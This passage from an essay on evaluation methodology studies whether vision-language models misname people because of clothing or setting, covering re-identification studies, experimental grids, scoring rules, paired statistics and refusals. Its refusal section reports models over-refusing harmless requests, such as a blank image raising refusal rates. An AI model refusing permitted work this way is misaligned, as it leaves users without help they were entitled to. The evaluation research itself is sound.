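Even a loss that comes from clothing differs from the fan's case, in which the shirt favours the wrong person, the player. When someone changes clothes between two photographs, the old shirt no longer favours the right person, but it doesn't have to favour anyone else. Its likelihood ratio in the odds calculation falls from a high value to about 1. Clothing favours the wrong person in re-identification only when someone else in the gallery happens to be dressed like the query, and the scores don't separate those cases from the rest. PRCC is therefore better evidence that clothing helps these systems than that it misleads them.

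### A vision-language model as the judge

In *VLM-as-a-Judge for Person Re-Identification*, Dominguez-Dager, Cazorla and Lepetit (2026) tested a vision-language model on this kind of matching. They used CHIRLA, a dataset of 22 people recorded over seven months by seven cameras in an indoor office. The participants changed clothes between sessions.

Two specialised systems, DIFFER and SapiensID, each ranked the gallery. If both put the same person first, the pipeline accepted that answer. If they disagreed, it merged the top eight images from each system and gave them to Qwen3.6-27B, an open model from 2026, which ranked them by likelihood. The table shows the rank-1 accuracy of SapiensID alone and of the whole pipeline.

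| Test | Time between images | People in the queries | SapiensID alone | Whole pipeline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reappearance | Same session | 21 | 65.5% | 77.4% |
| Multi-camera | Same session | 19 | 61.3% | 76.1% |
| Multi-camera, long-term | Different days | 11 | 43.4% | 57.0% |
| Long-term | Different days | 10 | 35.5% | 46.9% |

The judge raised scores on all four tests by 11 to 15 points, but it didn't narrow the gap between same-session and cross-day results. SapiensID alone averaged about 24 points lower across days than within a session, and the whole pipeline averaged about 25 points lower.

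These scores partly reflect the two specialised systems, since Qwen saw only the queries on which they disagreed. The published figures allow an estimate of how well Qwen did by itself. Let $R$ be the accuracy of the whole pipeline, $g$ the share of queries that went to the judge, $c$ the accuracy on the others, and $r$ the share of the judge's queries for which the right person was on the list. The judge's accuracy when it could have succeeded is then

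$$j = \frac{R - (1-g)\,c}{g\,r}$$

For the long-term test, this gives (0.469 − 0.254 × 0.642) / (0.746 × 0.839), or about 49%. The same calculation gives 53% for the multi-camera test across days, and 76% and 79% for the two tests within a session. These estimates are approximate because Dominguez-Dager and colleagues average over several subsets of the data, but the drop is too large for the averaging to explain. When the pictures came from different days, the model chose somebody else about half the time even though the right person was present.

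Clothing is an obvious possible explanation for the lower scores across days, but people also cut their hair and the light changes. Someone who walks past the same camera twice in one session may also have much the same pose and expression. The tests also cover different people, with about 20 in the queries within a session and only 10 or 11 in those across days, so a few people who are hard to recognise could lower the long-term scores considerably. Isolating the effect of clothing would require pictures of people in the same outfit on different days, and the study has no such condition.

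The prompt told Qwen to compare body shape, build, skin tone, gender and apparent age, but didn't mention faces. It also told the model not to use clothing as its main evidence, but allowed it to consider style of dress when unsure. When Dominguez-Dager and colleagues removed both clothing instructions, accuracy fell by 0.6 points, which could easily be chance. However, they tried this only on the reappearance test, within a single session, where relying on clothes would usually do no harm. It is still unknown whether the instructions help across days, when they ought to matter most.

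One of their examples does show a misleading cue, but the cue is hair, not clothing. Qwen treated long hair as a sign that the person was a woman and moved three pictures of the right person from ranks 2 to 4 down to ranks 9 to 11.

### Cropping to the face

If clothing and background distract a model from the face, removing them should help. Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2025) tried this in *VLM²-Bench* on questions about whether photographs show the same person, how many different people appear in a set, and which pictures belong together. They paired each photograph of a person with one of somebody else that CLIP rated as very similar, so the clothes and the scene often gave little help.

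People answered 97.1% of the same-person questions correctly, compared with 80.0% for Qwen2.5-VL-7B (2025) and 50.0% for GPT-4o (2024). A model got credit only if it judged both a statement and its negation correctly, so it could not gain by always agreeing.

Zhang and colleagues then used a face detector to crop each picture to the face and repeated the test with GPT-4o and three open models. Almost none of the models did better with the cropped pictures, and performance tended to drop. They conclude that the models can't perceive faces well enough. Cropping to the object did help GPT-4o on similar questions about objects, so trouble with cropped pictures doesn't fully explain its result on faces.

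Their conclusion is plausible, but a crop, like a plain background, removes useful cues along with misleading ones. Losing a helpful haircut could offset the gain from removing a misleading jacket, so the result doesn't show that clothing was harmless.

Cropping the photograph to the fan's face would have the same problem. If the model calls him a player in the full photograph and a stranger in the crop, something outside the face caused the difference, but it could be the shirt, the scarf or the stadium. Changing only the shirt in the full photograph would show the shirt's effect much more clearly.

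### What a wrong name shows

Shahgir, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *VLMs Need Words*, came across a mistake that looks much like the fan's. To find out which celebrities InternVL3.5-14B (2025) could identify, they gave it four pictures each of 21 famous men and asked who each one was. For Lionel Messi, its answers were "Cristiano Ronaldo" twice, then "Chris Hemsworth" and "Aaron Hernandez".

The study offers no evidence that the Messi pictures showed a football shirt, which might otherwise explain the two "Ronaldo" answers. An image generator produced the close-up faces in the main dataset and also changed the clothes and hairstyles. Shahgir and colleagues don't state whether they made the Messi pictures in the same way. If they did, the pictures may not have included a football shirt.

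The other answers make the shirt a less convincing explanation. Hemsworth is an actor and Hernandez played American football. For Son Heung-min, another footballer, the model's answers included the actors Lee Min-ho and Lee Jong-suk. The model recognised Barack Obama and Donald Trump every time and Ronaldo once, but never recognised any of the other 18 men. A model this poor at recognising faces will give many wrong names, and some will seem to have a reason.

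The model may have answered "Ronaldo" because of the football clothing, because of the face, or because it falls back on a famous name. It gave that answer three times in 84, always for a footballer. This fits the clothing explanation, but it fits the other two explanations nearly as well, because only four of the 21 men weren't East Asian and two of those four were Messi and Ronaldo. To tell which explanation is right, a tester would need pictures of Messi with and without football clothing, and pictures of other men in the same clothes.

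A pattern of errors is more informative than a single wrong name. In an early example, a system in *Pose-Aware Person Recognition* (2017) tended to mistake footballers for their teammates. We would expect this if the system relied on the shirt, which identifies the team but not the player. However, teammates also appear in the same matches, under the same floodlights and often in front of the same photographers, so the pattern doesn't isolate the shirt as the cause.

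### When a shirt does identify its wearer

In a basketball game, shirt colour and number are normally enough to identify a player from the team lists. Teammates wear different numbers, and opponents who share a number wear different colours. To identify a player, the system in *Towards Comprehensive Basketball Understanding* (2026) takes eight crops of them from a video and uses Qwen3.5-9B to read the colour and number of the shirt.

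A separate tool compares the player's face with official portraits. It measures the distance between the face's numerical vector and each portrait's, and returns the closest name only if that distance is 0.6 or less. Checking the shirt and face separately can reveal a conflict between them. If the shirt belongs to player A but the face doesn't match his portrait, there is reason to doubt the identification based on the shirt. A vision-language model that answers in one step doesn't show this conflict.

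The shirt is the system's best evidence, but it is reliable here only because the system looks at players on a court. If a system applied the team list to everyone in the arena, it could read every shirt correctly and still misidentify people, because spectators can wear players' shirts too.

Even on the court, a system can read a shirt number correctly and assign it to the wrong athlete. *Native Association* (2026) examines systems that find the athletes with one program, read the text with another, and then attach each number to whichever athlete's outline overlaps it. These systems can make this mistake when players stand in front of one another. The same could happen with the fan if a player walks past behind him. Asking the model for the number and then for a description of the person wearing it would reveal the error.

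Some tests base the correct answer on clothing. *MVP-Bench* (2024) includes a pair of images that show a man dressed as a gentleman in one and as a convict in the other. A multiple-choice question asks for his role in the second image. The correct option is that he is a real convict, and the wrong ones include an actor filming a scene, although the outfit alone can't rule that out. A model that scores well on questions like this has learned to infer roles from clothing, which would also lead it to call the fan a footballer. A test of misleading clothing must take its correct answers from a source other than the clothes.

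### A grid of people, shirts and settings

The shirt experiment needs two people, two shirts and two settings, in every combination. The people are player A and actor B from the odds calculation, both famous enough for the model to identify. Each appears in A's club shirt and in a plain one, on a pitch and in an ordinary street, which makes eight images. The question for each image is "Who is this?"

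| Shirt and setting | Player A | Actor B |
|---|---|---|
| Club shirt, pitch | Everything points to A | The face points to B, everything else to A |
| Club shirt, street | Face and shirt point to A | The face points to B, the shirt to A |
| Plain shirt, pitch | The face points to A, the pitch to a footballer | The face points to B, the pitch to a footballer |
| Plain shirt, street | Only the face helps | Only the face helps |

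*Mind the Gap* (2026) crossed cues in a similar way, combining one person's face with another's hair and different surroundings to test whether a system could still match a photograph to a sketch. The shirt experiment also includes every combination of its cues, so each cue appears both with and without the other.

The plain shirt in the street is the control for everything else, and the tester should look at it first. If the model can't name both men there, it doesn't know the faces well enough, and the pair has to go. Once both pass, each comparison answers a different question:

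| Images to compare | What the comparison isolates |
|---|---|
| B in the club shirt and in the plain shirt, both in the street | How far the shirt misleads |
| B on the pitch and in the street, both in the plain shirt | How far the setting misleads |
| A in the club shirt and in the plain shirt, both in the street | How far the shirt helps when it is right |
| A and B, both in the club shirt on the pitch | Whether the face still affects the answer |

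The third comparison is easy to leave out because the model should name A in both images. But if it names him less often in a plain shirt, its usual success with footballers depends partly on their clothes, and training it to ignore shirts would make it worse at naming them. The last comparison detects a model that relies entirely on the shirt and names A no matter who is wearing it.

All eight images together can also show whether the shirt and the pitch reinforce each other. Let $N_A$ be the share of images on which the model names A. For pictures of B, the extra effect of the shirt on the pitch is

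$$[N_A(\text{club, pitch}) - N_A(\text{plain, pitch})] - [N_A(\text{club, street}) - N_A(\text{plain, street})]$$

A positive result means that the shirt misleads the model more on the pitch than in the street. This can happen even if the model does not count related cues twice. Suppose the face favours B by 100 to 1, the shirt favours A by 20 to 1, and the pitch favours A by 10 to 1 even when the shirt is already known. Neither the shirt nor the pitch alone outweighs the face, but together they favour A by 200 to 1, so a model that reasoned perfectly would switch to A only when both were present.

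The face should therefore be large and sharp enough to be stronger evidence of identity than the shirt and the setting combined. If a model then reliably names B in a plain shirt but mistakes B for A in the club shirt, the error is much harder to defend.

### Choosing the shirts and the pairs

A club shirt without a name or number could belong to any player in the squad. If the model identifies B as a player from the club other than A, the shirt has misled it, but a tester who listed only A as the rival would miss this. The tester should record both A and "any current player of the club" as rivals in advance. Adding A's number narrows the rival to A but also gives the model something to read. That version is better run as a separate grid, so that an effect of the number isn't mistaken for an effect of the club's colours.

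The plain shirt also needs some thought, because a white T-shirt differs from a red club shirt in colour, badge and sponsor. A plain red shirt keeps the colour and removes the rest. If the model names A when the person wears the club shirt but not the plain red one, the badge or sponsor must matter. Another club's shirt is a useful third control. If the model names that club's players, it is relying on the specific club. If it still names A, it may be treating any football shirt as a sign of one very famous player.

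A and B should be similar in sex, age and general appearance. Otherwise the model can reject A without using details of the face, and the shirt will seem to have no effect. Shahgir and colleagues restricted their celebrity dataset to East Asian men so that models couldn't separate people by ethnicity or gender. For the shirt experiment, an actor with A's build and hair colour makes a harder test than one who looks nothing like him.

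Testing one pair isn't enough, however many photographs the tester takes. The actor might happen to resemble the player, or the player might be so famous that the model names him no matter who is pictured. A useful test repeats the grid with dozens of pairs from different clubs.

### Famous, consenting and synthetic people

A tester needs to use famous people to find out whether a link the model learned in training leads it to the wrong name. The training data probably includes thousands of pictures of A in his club shirt, but no comparable set for a stranger. The tester will usually have to edit photographs to build the grid, with the same controls as for any other image pair. Some models refuse to name real people, so the scoring needs a separate category for refusals.

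The tester also has to check that the model knows the people pictured. Shahgir and colleagues counted a celebrity as known if the model named them in at least one of four pictures. That was enough for their purpose, but it is too lenient here. A model with a 10% chance of naming the person correctly in each picture would pass about 34% of the time, since 1 − 0.9⁴ ≈ 0.34. Such a model would also often misidentify people wearing plain shirts. Requiring the right name in nearly every plain-shirt picture gives a cleaner comparison, but it excludes people whose faces are less familiar to the model, and a shirt probably influences its answers more for them. The list of people who qualify will differ from model to model.

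Two consenting volunteers can swap shirts and stand on the same mark in front of the same camera, so the tester doesn't need to edit the clothes in the images. The tester first has to identify the volunteers to the model. Xue, Baid and colleagues (2026) tested whether models could recognize five housemates from named photographs in *Personal Visual Context Learning in Large Multimodal Models*. They gave each model about five photographs of a housemate from the first day of a recording, then asked whether that person appeared in a picture from the sixth or seventh day. Random guessing would score 50%. Gemini 3.1 Pro (2026) scored 88.75% and InternVL3.5-8B (2025) scored 62.5%.

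Without the named photographs, Gemini scored 54.5%, close to chance, which confirms that it didn't already know the housemates. A tester should run the same check on volunteers. The study can't isolate the effect of clothing because it has no matching questions with the housemates in their first-day clothes.

With named photographs of volunteers, the tester can control the link between the person and the shirt, which isn't possible with famous people. In one version, both volunteers, A and B, wear plain shirts in all their named photographs. In the other, A always wears the club shirt and B never does. The test pictures are the same in both versions. If the model mistakes B in the club shirt for A only in the second version, it learned the link from the named photographs. This measures how a model uses an association it has just seen, which may differ from how it uses one from training.

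The prompt must make clear which picture is which. In the CHIRLA study, adding a sentence that identified the query image raised accuracy on the reappearance test from 64.5% to 73.0%. Reversing the order of the two systems' suggestions changed Qwen's first choice for 18% to 31% of the queries it judged. With named photographs of two volunteers, the tester should label every image and show each volunteer's set first half the time. Otherwise, an apparent preference for one volunteer could be a preference for whoever came first.

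Synthetic people suit versions of the test that need many faces or that the tester wants to publish, because the pictures show nobody real. *StylisticBias* (2026) has a suitable method, although it studies social bias rather than naming. It generates a portrait on a plain white background, then prompts the generator to change the style of clothing while keeping the same face, background and studio lighting. The generator may still alter the face, so the tester has to check that the faces match.

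A synthetic man has no career and doesn't appear in the model's training data, so a wrong name can't show that the model mistook one person in that data for another. He works well for testing whether the model can tell a player from a spectator, as long as something other than his clothes, such as a seat in the stands, determines the answer. He can also replace a volunteer in the version of the test that uses named photographs.

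Results from strangers may not carry over to celebrities. When Shahgir and colleagues asked Qwen3-VL-8B (2025) to find the same face in a second picture, it succeeded 83.9% of the time with celebrities it knew and 65.7% with synthetic people. If it perceives unfamiliar faces less well, a shirt could influence it more with strangers. But the effect could instead be larger for celebrities, because only famous players have shirts that the model has learned to associate with them. The people in a test therefore need to resemble the people the tester wants to learn about, such as famous footballers for questions about footballers, or volunteers for a company whose customers upload pictures of their friends.

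## Scoring the answers and calculating the effect

Suppose a tester has pictures of 200 people, each shown in a plain shirt, in a rival's club shirt, and in a patterned shirt that belongs to no club. The tester writes down each person's rival before asking the model "Who is this?" about every picture. Most of the calculations below use this invented data set.

| Shirt | Right name | Rival's name | Any other answer |
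|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 160 | 4 | 36 |
| Rival's club | 124 | 38 | 38 |

In the patterned shirt, the model names 156 people correctly.

### Accuracy drop and cue-following rate

The *accuracy drop* is accuracy without the misleading cue minus accuracy with it, on the same people:

$$\text{drop} = \frac{160}{200} - \frac{124}{200} = 80\% - 62\% = 18 \text{ points}$$

The patterned shirt is the neutral edit. Accuracy with it is 78%, so 2 of the 18 points come from changing the shirt and the other 16 from the club.

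The *cue-following rate* is the share of all test images on which the model names the rival:

$$\text{cue-following rate} = \frac{\text{images on which the model names the rival}}{\text{all images}}$$

The rate at which the model confuses the two people rises from 4 in 200 (2%) to 38 in 200 (19%) when the shirt changes. Since the model confuses them 2% of the time anyway, only the 17-point rise can be due to the change of shirt, and the tester should check how much of that rise also appears with the patterned shirt.

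Accuracy can fall for reasons unrelated to the rival, such as when the new collar hides part of the chin. Here the other wrong answers rise only from 36 to 38, so nearly all of the drop in accuracy comes from answers that name the rival. The cue-following rate also covers people the model couldn't name before the clothing changed. Accuracy on them can't fall, but the model can still start calling them by the player's name.

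### Why distraction likelihood misleads on its own

*Vision Language Models are Confused Tourists*, the study that added foreign flags and landmarks to pictures, uses a third measure. *Distraction likelihood* is the probability that the model names the rival, given that its answer is wrong:

$$\text{DL} = P(\text{rival} \mid \text{wrong}) = \frac{\text{cue-following rate}}{1 - \text{accuracy}}$$

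In the club shirt the model makes 76 errors and names the rival in 38 of them, so its distraction likelihood is 50%. Compare it with a second invented model that makes only 10 errors on the same 200 images:

| | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|
| Errors | 76 | 10 |
| Errors that name the rival | 38 | 8 |
| Distraction likelihood | 50% | 80% |
| Cue-following rate | 19% | 4% |

The second model looks much worse on distraction likelihood, even though the shirt misleads it less than a quarter as often as it misleads the first model. The second model makes few other errors, so the rival accounts for most of its wrong answers.

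Something like this may have happened with real models. Irawan and colleagues found that the Qwen3-VL models (2025) were more accurate overall than InternVL3.5 (2025) but had a higher distraction likelihood, which they read as a pronounced vulnerability to the added cue. The distraction likelihood alone doesn't support that reading. Across all their data, however, lower accuracy went with higher distraction likelihood (a correlation of −0.76), so the measure doesn't always rank models backwards.

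They also say that distraction likelihood shows what caused an error. To establish that, they would need to know how often a model named the rival country before its flag was added. Half of their rivals were either the nearest country or the one with the most similar item, which a model could easily confuse with the correct country even without a flag. Distraction likelihood is still useful for describing errors if it is reported with accuracy and the cue-following rate.

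### Could the drop be chance?

Both scores come from the same people, so the tester can look at how each person's result changed:

| | Right in club shirt | Wrong in club shirt |
|---|---|---|
| Right in plain shirt | 118 | 42 |
| Wrong in plain shirt | 6 | 34 |

The 152 people in the first and last cells got the same result twice and carry no information about a difference between the shirts. If the shirt made no difference, the other 48 should split about evenly. *McNemar's test* measures how far they depart from that. With $b$ people going from right to wrong and $c$ from wrong to right,

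$$\chi^2 = \frac{(b-c)^2}{b+c} = \frac{(42-6)^2}{48} = 27.0$$

Chance alone produces a value above 3.84 only 5% of the time, so 27.0 is very strong evidence of a real difference. *Evaluating Ukrainian Grammatical Competence in Language Models* (2026) uses a slightly more cautious version that subtracts 1 from the difference before squaring it, which gives 25.5 here. An exact calculation is safer when few people's results change. *MameLoshnLM* (2026), which tests a Yiddish language model, uses one that treats each changed result as a fair coin toss. A split at least as uneven as 42 to 6 would occur by chance about once in ten million tries.

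A test of this kind says whether there is an effect. To say how large it is, the tester needs an interval. The standard error of the drop, for $n$ people, is

$$\text{SE} = \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{(b+c) - \frac{(b-c)^2}{n}} = \frac{\sqrt{48 - 6.48}}{200} \approx 3.2 \text{ points}$$

and the 95% interval is 1.96 standard errors either side of 18, or about 12 to 24 points. The 16-point effect needs its own interval, from a table that compares the patterned shirt with the club shirt.

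*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends paired calculations like this one whenever two scores come from the same questions. If the tester had ignored the pairing, the interval would have widened to about 9 to 27 points. With different people in each shirt, the tester would need about 380 in each group to match the precision of these 200.

Smaller effects need more people. For a true drop of $\delta$, when a share $d$ of people change in either direction, the number needed for an 80% chance of detecting it is roughly

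$$n \approx \left(\frac{1.96\sqrt{d} + 0.84\sqrt{d-\delta^2}}{\delta}\right)^2$$

For a drop of 5 points with 10% of people changing, this comes to about 310.

### More photographs, more cues, more models

Five photographs of each of 200 people make 1,000 image pairs, but these give less information than pairs from 1,000 different people, because a model that reliably recognizes a face will tend to get all five right. If the changes in score for one person's photographs have a correlation of 0.5, the formula for correlated measurements makes five of them equivalent to 5/3 independent ones, so the 1,000 pairs are equivalent to about 333 independent pairs. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* accounts for this by *clustering*, which widens the standard error when questions come in related groups. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) extends the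 paired and clustered methods to more than two models.

Testing many cues also raises the chance of a false positive. If a tester tries ten cues on two models and none has any effect, the chance that at least one of the 20 tests falls below the usual 5% threshold is about 64%, assuming the tests are independent. Correcting for the number of tests can change which differences count as statistically significant. In *evalci*, a software library for such comparisons, Chandrahas (2026) compared nine language models' published scores on MMLU, a text test of general knowledge. After correcting for all 36 pairs of models, he found that three of the eight gaps between neighbours in the ranking were not statistically significant.

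### Asking the same question more than once

Most models choose their words partly at random, and a number called the *temperature* sets how much. Chandrahas warns that one model's results can differ between runs by more than the reported gap between two models. In a shirt test, this randomness adds people to both changed cells of the table, since the model's answers for some people would switch between right and wrong even if the tester showed it the identical picture twice.

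Where the model allows it, a temperature of zero removes most of this variation. Otherwise, the tester can ask each question five times and score each person by the number of correct answers, such as three out of five. McNemar's test doesn't suit these scores because it requires each result to be either right or wrong. *Analyzing the Sensitivity of Vision Language Models in Visual Question Answering* (2025) uses McNemar's test for yes/no and numeric answers, and the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which compares the sizes of paired differences, for graded open-ended answers. Asking five times makes each person's score steadier, but the sample is still 200 people.

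The question's wording also affects the result. Li and colleagues set the temperature to zero for *ORIC* and averaged the results over four phrasings, such as "Is there a train in the image?" and "Can you see a train in the image?" The tester has to use the same temperature and phrasings for both images of a pair.

### Everyone, or only the people the model recognised?

Of the 160 people the model named in a plain shirt, it failed to name 42 (26%) in the club shirt. This is a sensible way to measure how often the shirt overrides a face the model knows, and it gives the more dramatic number, but the same number can appear even when the shirt has no effect.

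Suppose a model has an 80% chance of naming a person correctly each time, whatever they wear. If the tester keeps only the people it named correctly in a plain shirt and tries them again in the club shirt, it will name about 80% of them correctly, so accuracy will seem to have fallen from 100% to 80%. Testing all 200 people in both shirts would show no drop on average, because lucky answers in the club shirt would balance lucky answers in the plain one. Keeping only the people a model got right has the same flaw as collecting a test set from a model's errors.

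The tester can fix this by using a separate plain-shirt photograph, left out of the scores, to decide who counts as recognised. The tester should then report results for all 200 people and for the recognised ones separately. The full set shows the overall effect, and the recognised group comes closer to isolating the conflict between face and shirt.

### Open questions and lists of options

An open question ("Who is this?") and a multiple-choice question ("Is this player A, actor B, C or D?") can give very different results for the same picture. On agricultural photographs, *Open-weight vision-language models remain unreliable for agricultural image understanding across 372 datasets* (2025) found accuracy 12 to 28 points lower with open questions than with multiple choice. Some of the gap may come from answers that describe a plant disease correctly without using the dataset's name for it.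 For questions about videos, *What Does Multiple Choice Actually Measure?* (2026) found multiple choice easier on every dataset. Models also kept about half of their multiple-choice accuracy without the video.

The order of the options can reveal the correct answer. In one experiment for *Where Do Vision Language Models Fail at 3D Reasoning?* (2026), the researchers listed five possible volumes by size and deliberately put the correct one third every time. Gemma 4 31B (2026) scored 35.0% on the open question and 78.0% with the options. With the options but no picture, it chose the third option every time and scored 100%.

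The choice of wrong options can also greatly affect a model's accuracy. In *FaceXBench*, a test of how well models understand faces, Narayan, VS and Patel (2025) asked LLaVA-OneVision (2024) to estimate people's ages. The model was right 88% of the time when the wrong options were random and 53% when they were close to the true age.

For the shirt test, a list of options has a further drawback because it must include the rival. A model that is unsure of actor B's face might never think of player A, but it can easily choose A after reading A's name beside a picture of A's shirt. The list can therefore raise the cue-following rate as well as accuracy. The main result should come from an open question, which is closer to what users ask. If the tester uses options, they should be the same and in the same order for both images in a pair, but shuffled between pairs. One option should be "I can't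 tell". *Seeing without Looking* (2026) makes a similar change to yes/no questions by adding "unknown".

*Seeing without Looking* also uses a measure that can detect a cue's effect when accuracy doesn't change. It ranks every token (a word or piece of a word) by the probability that the model would produce it first, and records the rank of the right entity's first token. A shirt might push that token from second place to tenth, which wouldn't affect accuracy because the answer was already wrong. The method requires access to the model's probabilities, and it can't distinguish between two people whose names begin with the same token.

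### Deciding whether a name is right

Scoring open answers requires a rule for matching names. *Vision Language Models are Confused Tourists* uses a list of accepted names for each item and country. Its written rule counts a prediction as correct if the prediction appears within any accepted name, ignoring case. Taken literally, this rule accepts "Niger" for Nigeria and accepts an empty reply, since an empty string is part of every name. It also rejects "It comes from Indonesia", because the full sentence is not part of any name. The opposite rule, which looks for an accepted name inside the reply, would accept "This is not Cristiano Ronaldo".

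Asking for the name alone in a fixed format prevents most of these mistakes. The lists of accepted names also have to be equally complete for both people. If the tester records four nicknames for the footballer but only the actor's full name, the scoring will favor the rival answer over the right one for reasons unrelated to the shirt.

*Failing to See or Failing to Know?* (2026) avoids matching. For each picture it asks four yes/no questions, one with the true name and three with names of the same kind, such as other celebrities. The model passes only if it answers yes to the first and no to the rest. A model that always gives the same answer fails, and one that answers at random passes one time in 16. A tester could make the rival one of the three wrong names, though this again suggests the rival to the model.

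Many studies have a second model judge the answers. In *What Does Multiple Choice Actually Measure?*, scores from repeated runs of one judge had a median standard deviation of only 0.03 points, but changing the judge moved scores for the same answers by up to 14.7 points. A judge may give consistent scores and still be wrong, so a human should check a sample of its decisions. The judge should also get no information about which shirt the person in the image wore. Li and colleagues first used a simple rule to look for "yes" or "no", then had GPT-5 judge only the replies where the rule found neither.

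### Refusals

A model that replies "I can't identify people in photographs" has neither named the man nor been misled by his shirt, but many tests count the reply as an error. In *FaceXBench*, Narayan and colleagues counted any reply without a recognisable option as wrong. GPT-4o (2024) scored 28% on identifying celebrities, about the same as random choice (29%), but 78% on high-resolution face recognition, so it could evidently use faces. It often declined to answer questions about age, gender and race, and refusal is a likely explanation for its celebrity score too.

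A tester who uses volunteers instead of celebrities can't assume that refusals will disappear. In *MMPB*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025) gave 23 models pictures or descriptions of people, with a placeholder instead of a name, then asked about those people in new pictures. As many as 2,237 of the 7,501 questions about people got evasive answers, even though the models weren't asked for anyone's real identity.

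Kim and colleagues found these replies by searching for phrases such as "I'm sorry". This missed many replies from Claude 3.7 Sonnet (2025), which more often said that it could only describe what was visible. Its accuracy was 15.8% when pictures introduced the people and things. The questions had either two or four options, so guessing would have scored at least 25%. The uncounted non-answers most likely explain the lower score.

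*MultiPriv* (2025), a privacy test, defines a refusal in its judge's instructions as a clear statement that the model can't or won't answer, or an excuse for avoiding the question. Any other reply, however poor, counts as an attempt. "A man in a red shirt" would therefore be an attempt, so a naming test needs a separate category for descriptions. *VISTA* (2026) divides refusals into empty replies, general warnings about judging by appearance, and explicit refusals to describe the person.

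"I don't know" should also be scored separately from a wrong name. In the celebrity test that Shahgir and colleagues ran, InternVL3.5-14B (2025) correctly named Cristiano Ronaldo in one of his four pictures, answered that it couldn't identify him in two, and called him Paul Walker, an actor, in the other. Only the last is a misidentification. *The Model Knows Your Project, Not You* (2026), which tests text models with questions about people by name, found that some models never answer "I don't know" and instead write a confident biography of the wrong person. A score that rewards any fluent answer would rank those models above ones that answer "I don't know" when they can't identify someone.

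Once refusals have their own category, the tester has to decide how to count them when calculating the accuracy drop. *JMed48k* (2026), a test built from Japanese medical licensing exams, compares three methods. The *strict* score counts refusals as wrong, the *conditional* score leaves them out, and the *imputed* score gives each one partial credit equal to the model's accuracy when forced to guess. Suppose another model correctly names 150 of 200 people in plain shirts and refuses to answer for 20. In club shirts, it correctly names 120 and refuses to answer for 50. When forced to guess, it is right 40% of the time.

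| Treatment of refusals | Plain shirt | Club shirt | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 75.0% | 60.0% | 15.0 points |
| Conditional | 83.3% | 80.0% | 3.3 points |
| Imputed | 79.0% | 70.0% | 9.0 points |

The model gave 30 wrong names with either shirt. The club shirt's main effect was to make it refuse more often, perhaps because a famous badge suggests a famous person. The strict score doesn't show this, but the conditional score leaves out the people the model refused to name, who may be the hardest to name and may also differ in other ways, such as race. *VISTA* found that Qwen2-VL (2024) refused 35% of the time for pictures of Black people and 51% for pictures of Asian people, so dropping its refusals would change the racial mix of the test. GPT-4o-mini (2024) refused less than 2% of the time for every group.

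A model can also give only valid answers without answering the question. On *ORIC*, Llama-3.2-11B-Vision (2024) answered no to every question about whether an object was present. It therefore got every "no" question right and every "yes" question wrong, for an accuracy of 50% and a macro F1 of 33.33. Li and colleagues attribute this to overfitted safety behavior concerning people's identities. That is hard to reconcile with the results of Hosseini and colleagues, whose Llama-3.2-11B model correctly answered yes about most everyday objects. A difference in the prompt, the model version or how the replies were read seems at least as likely an explanation.

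Whatever the cause, a model that always answers "no" would score 100% if the fan test asked "Is this man a player?" about 200 supporters and no real players. Its accuracy would not drop, whichever shirt the supporters wore. Including real players exposes the problem, because the model would answer "no" for them too.

### Scores without the picture, and scores from people

A tester can ask the question without the image to measure how much the wording alone affects the answer. If a model answers "player" 70% of the time to "Is this man a player or a spectator?" without seeing a picture, a similar rate with the club shirt would not be evidence that the shirt misled it. Kim and colleagues ran a similar check by blacking out the pictures, and six models answered 41.5% of the four-option recognition questions correctly. The researchers had expected up to 50%, because the description of the person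 ruled out two of the options.

Attaching a blank image can make a model refuse more often than it does with no image. *A Blank Image Moves the Refusal Threshold of Vision-Language Models* (2026) measured how often models refused 1,319 harmless requests. Gemma 3 12B (2025) refused 4.5% of them as text, 15.6% with a blank image attached and 15.5% with a photograph. Qwen3-VL-2B (2025) refused 40.0%, 74.1% and 77.6% in the same three conditions. In a test where refusals matter, a blank image is therefore a better baseline for the photographs than no image. The text-only version is still useful for showing what the question reveals by itself.

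The tester also needs to know how people do on the same pictures. A model can outscore people. On the celebrity questions in *FaceXBench*, people scored only about 33%, barely above chance, presumably because they didn't know the celebrities, while Qwen2-VL-72B (2024) scored 68.67%. The people who take the shirt test should therefore know both men by sight, and the tester should report the drop in their accuracy beside the model's.

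### When the background distorts the score

The measures so far assume that the two sets of images differ only in the cue. *Bias in Gender Bias Benchmarks* (Hirota, Hachiuma and colleagues, 2025) examines tests that don't meet this condition. In these tests, a model answers questions such as "Would this person be better suited to be a teacher?" about ordinary photographs of men and women. The bias score is the share of "yes" answers for men minus the share for women. But the men and women appear with different objects and in different places, so a difference in answers may come from the objects or places.

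To see how much the photographs differed by gender, the researchers trained classifiers on four standard datasets to guess a person's gender from one kind of feature at a time. The classifiers were right 71% to 81% of the time when given a list of the objects in the picture, 58% to 66% when given the background with the person blacked out, and 56% to 68% when given colour. Accuracy from lighting was near the 50% expected by chance in three of the four datasets.

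They then altered each feature and again measured the bias of six models from 2023 and 2024. Altering the lighting changed the bias scores by less than 10%. Blacking out a tenth of the objects, or slightly blurring the background, often changed them far more, even though people could still tell the person's gender in at least 99.5% of the altered pictures. In the most striking case, a weak blur changed LLaVA-OneVision-7B's score on COCO photographs by 166%.

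In absolute terms, that score moved from −1.13 to −3.01 percentage points. A change of 1.9 points is substantial for a measure this small, but "166%" makes the problem sound much larger. The small scores also made the rankings fragile. Qwen2-VL-7B went from the least biased of five models on one dataset to the second most biased when the researchers blacked out objects, but its score only rose from 0.65 to 1.10 points, and it had started just 0.03 points below the next model. The tables of scores have no intervals, so some of these changes could be noise.

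Hirota and colleagues show that current scores depend on objects and backgrounds, but their conclusion that the scores reflect such features *rather than* gender bias goes further than the evidence. Lighting works as a partial control, but a small change in brightness is a much milder edit than a black rectangle, so it doesn't rule out that the editing itself affected the scores. Features that predicted gender better tended to shift the scores more, though the correlation for these models was only 0.31.

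They recommend reporting each bias score with its average percentage change under such edits, and would trust a model with a score of 0.05 and a change of 10% over one with 0.03 and 50%. But with those changes, the first model's score would range from 0.045 to 0.055 and the second's from 0.015 to 0.045, so the second model at its most biased only matches the first at its least biased. Reporting the score for each version of the images is simpler and avoids this mistake.

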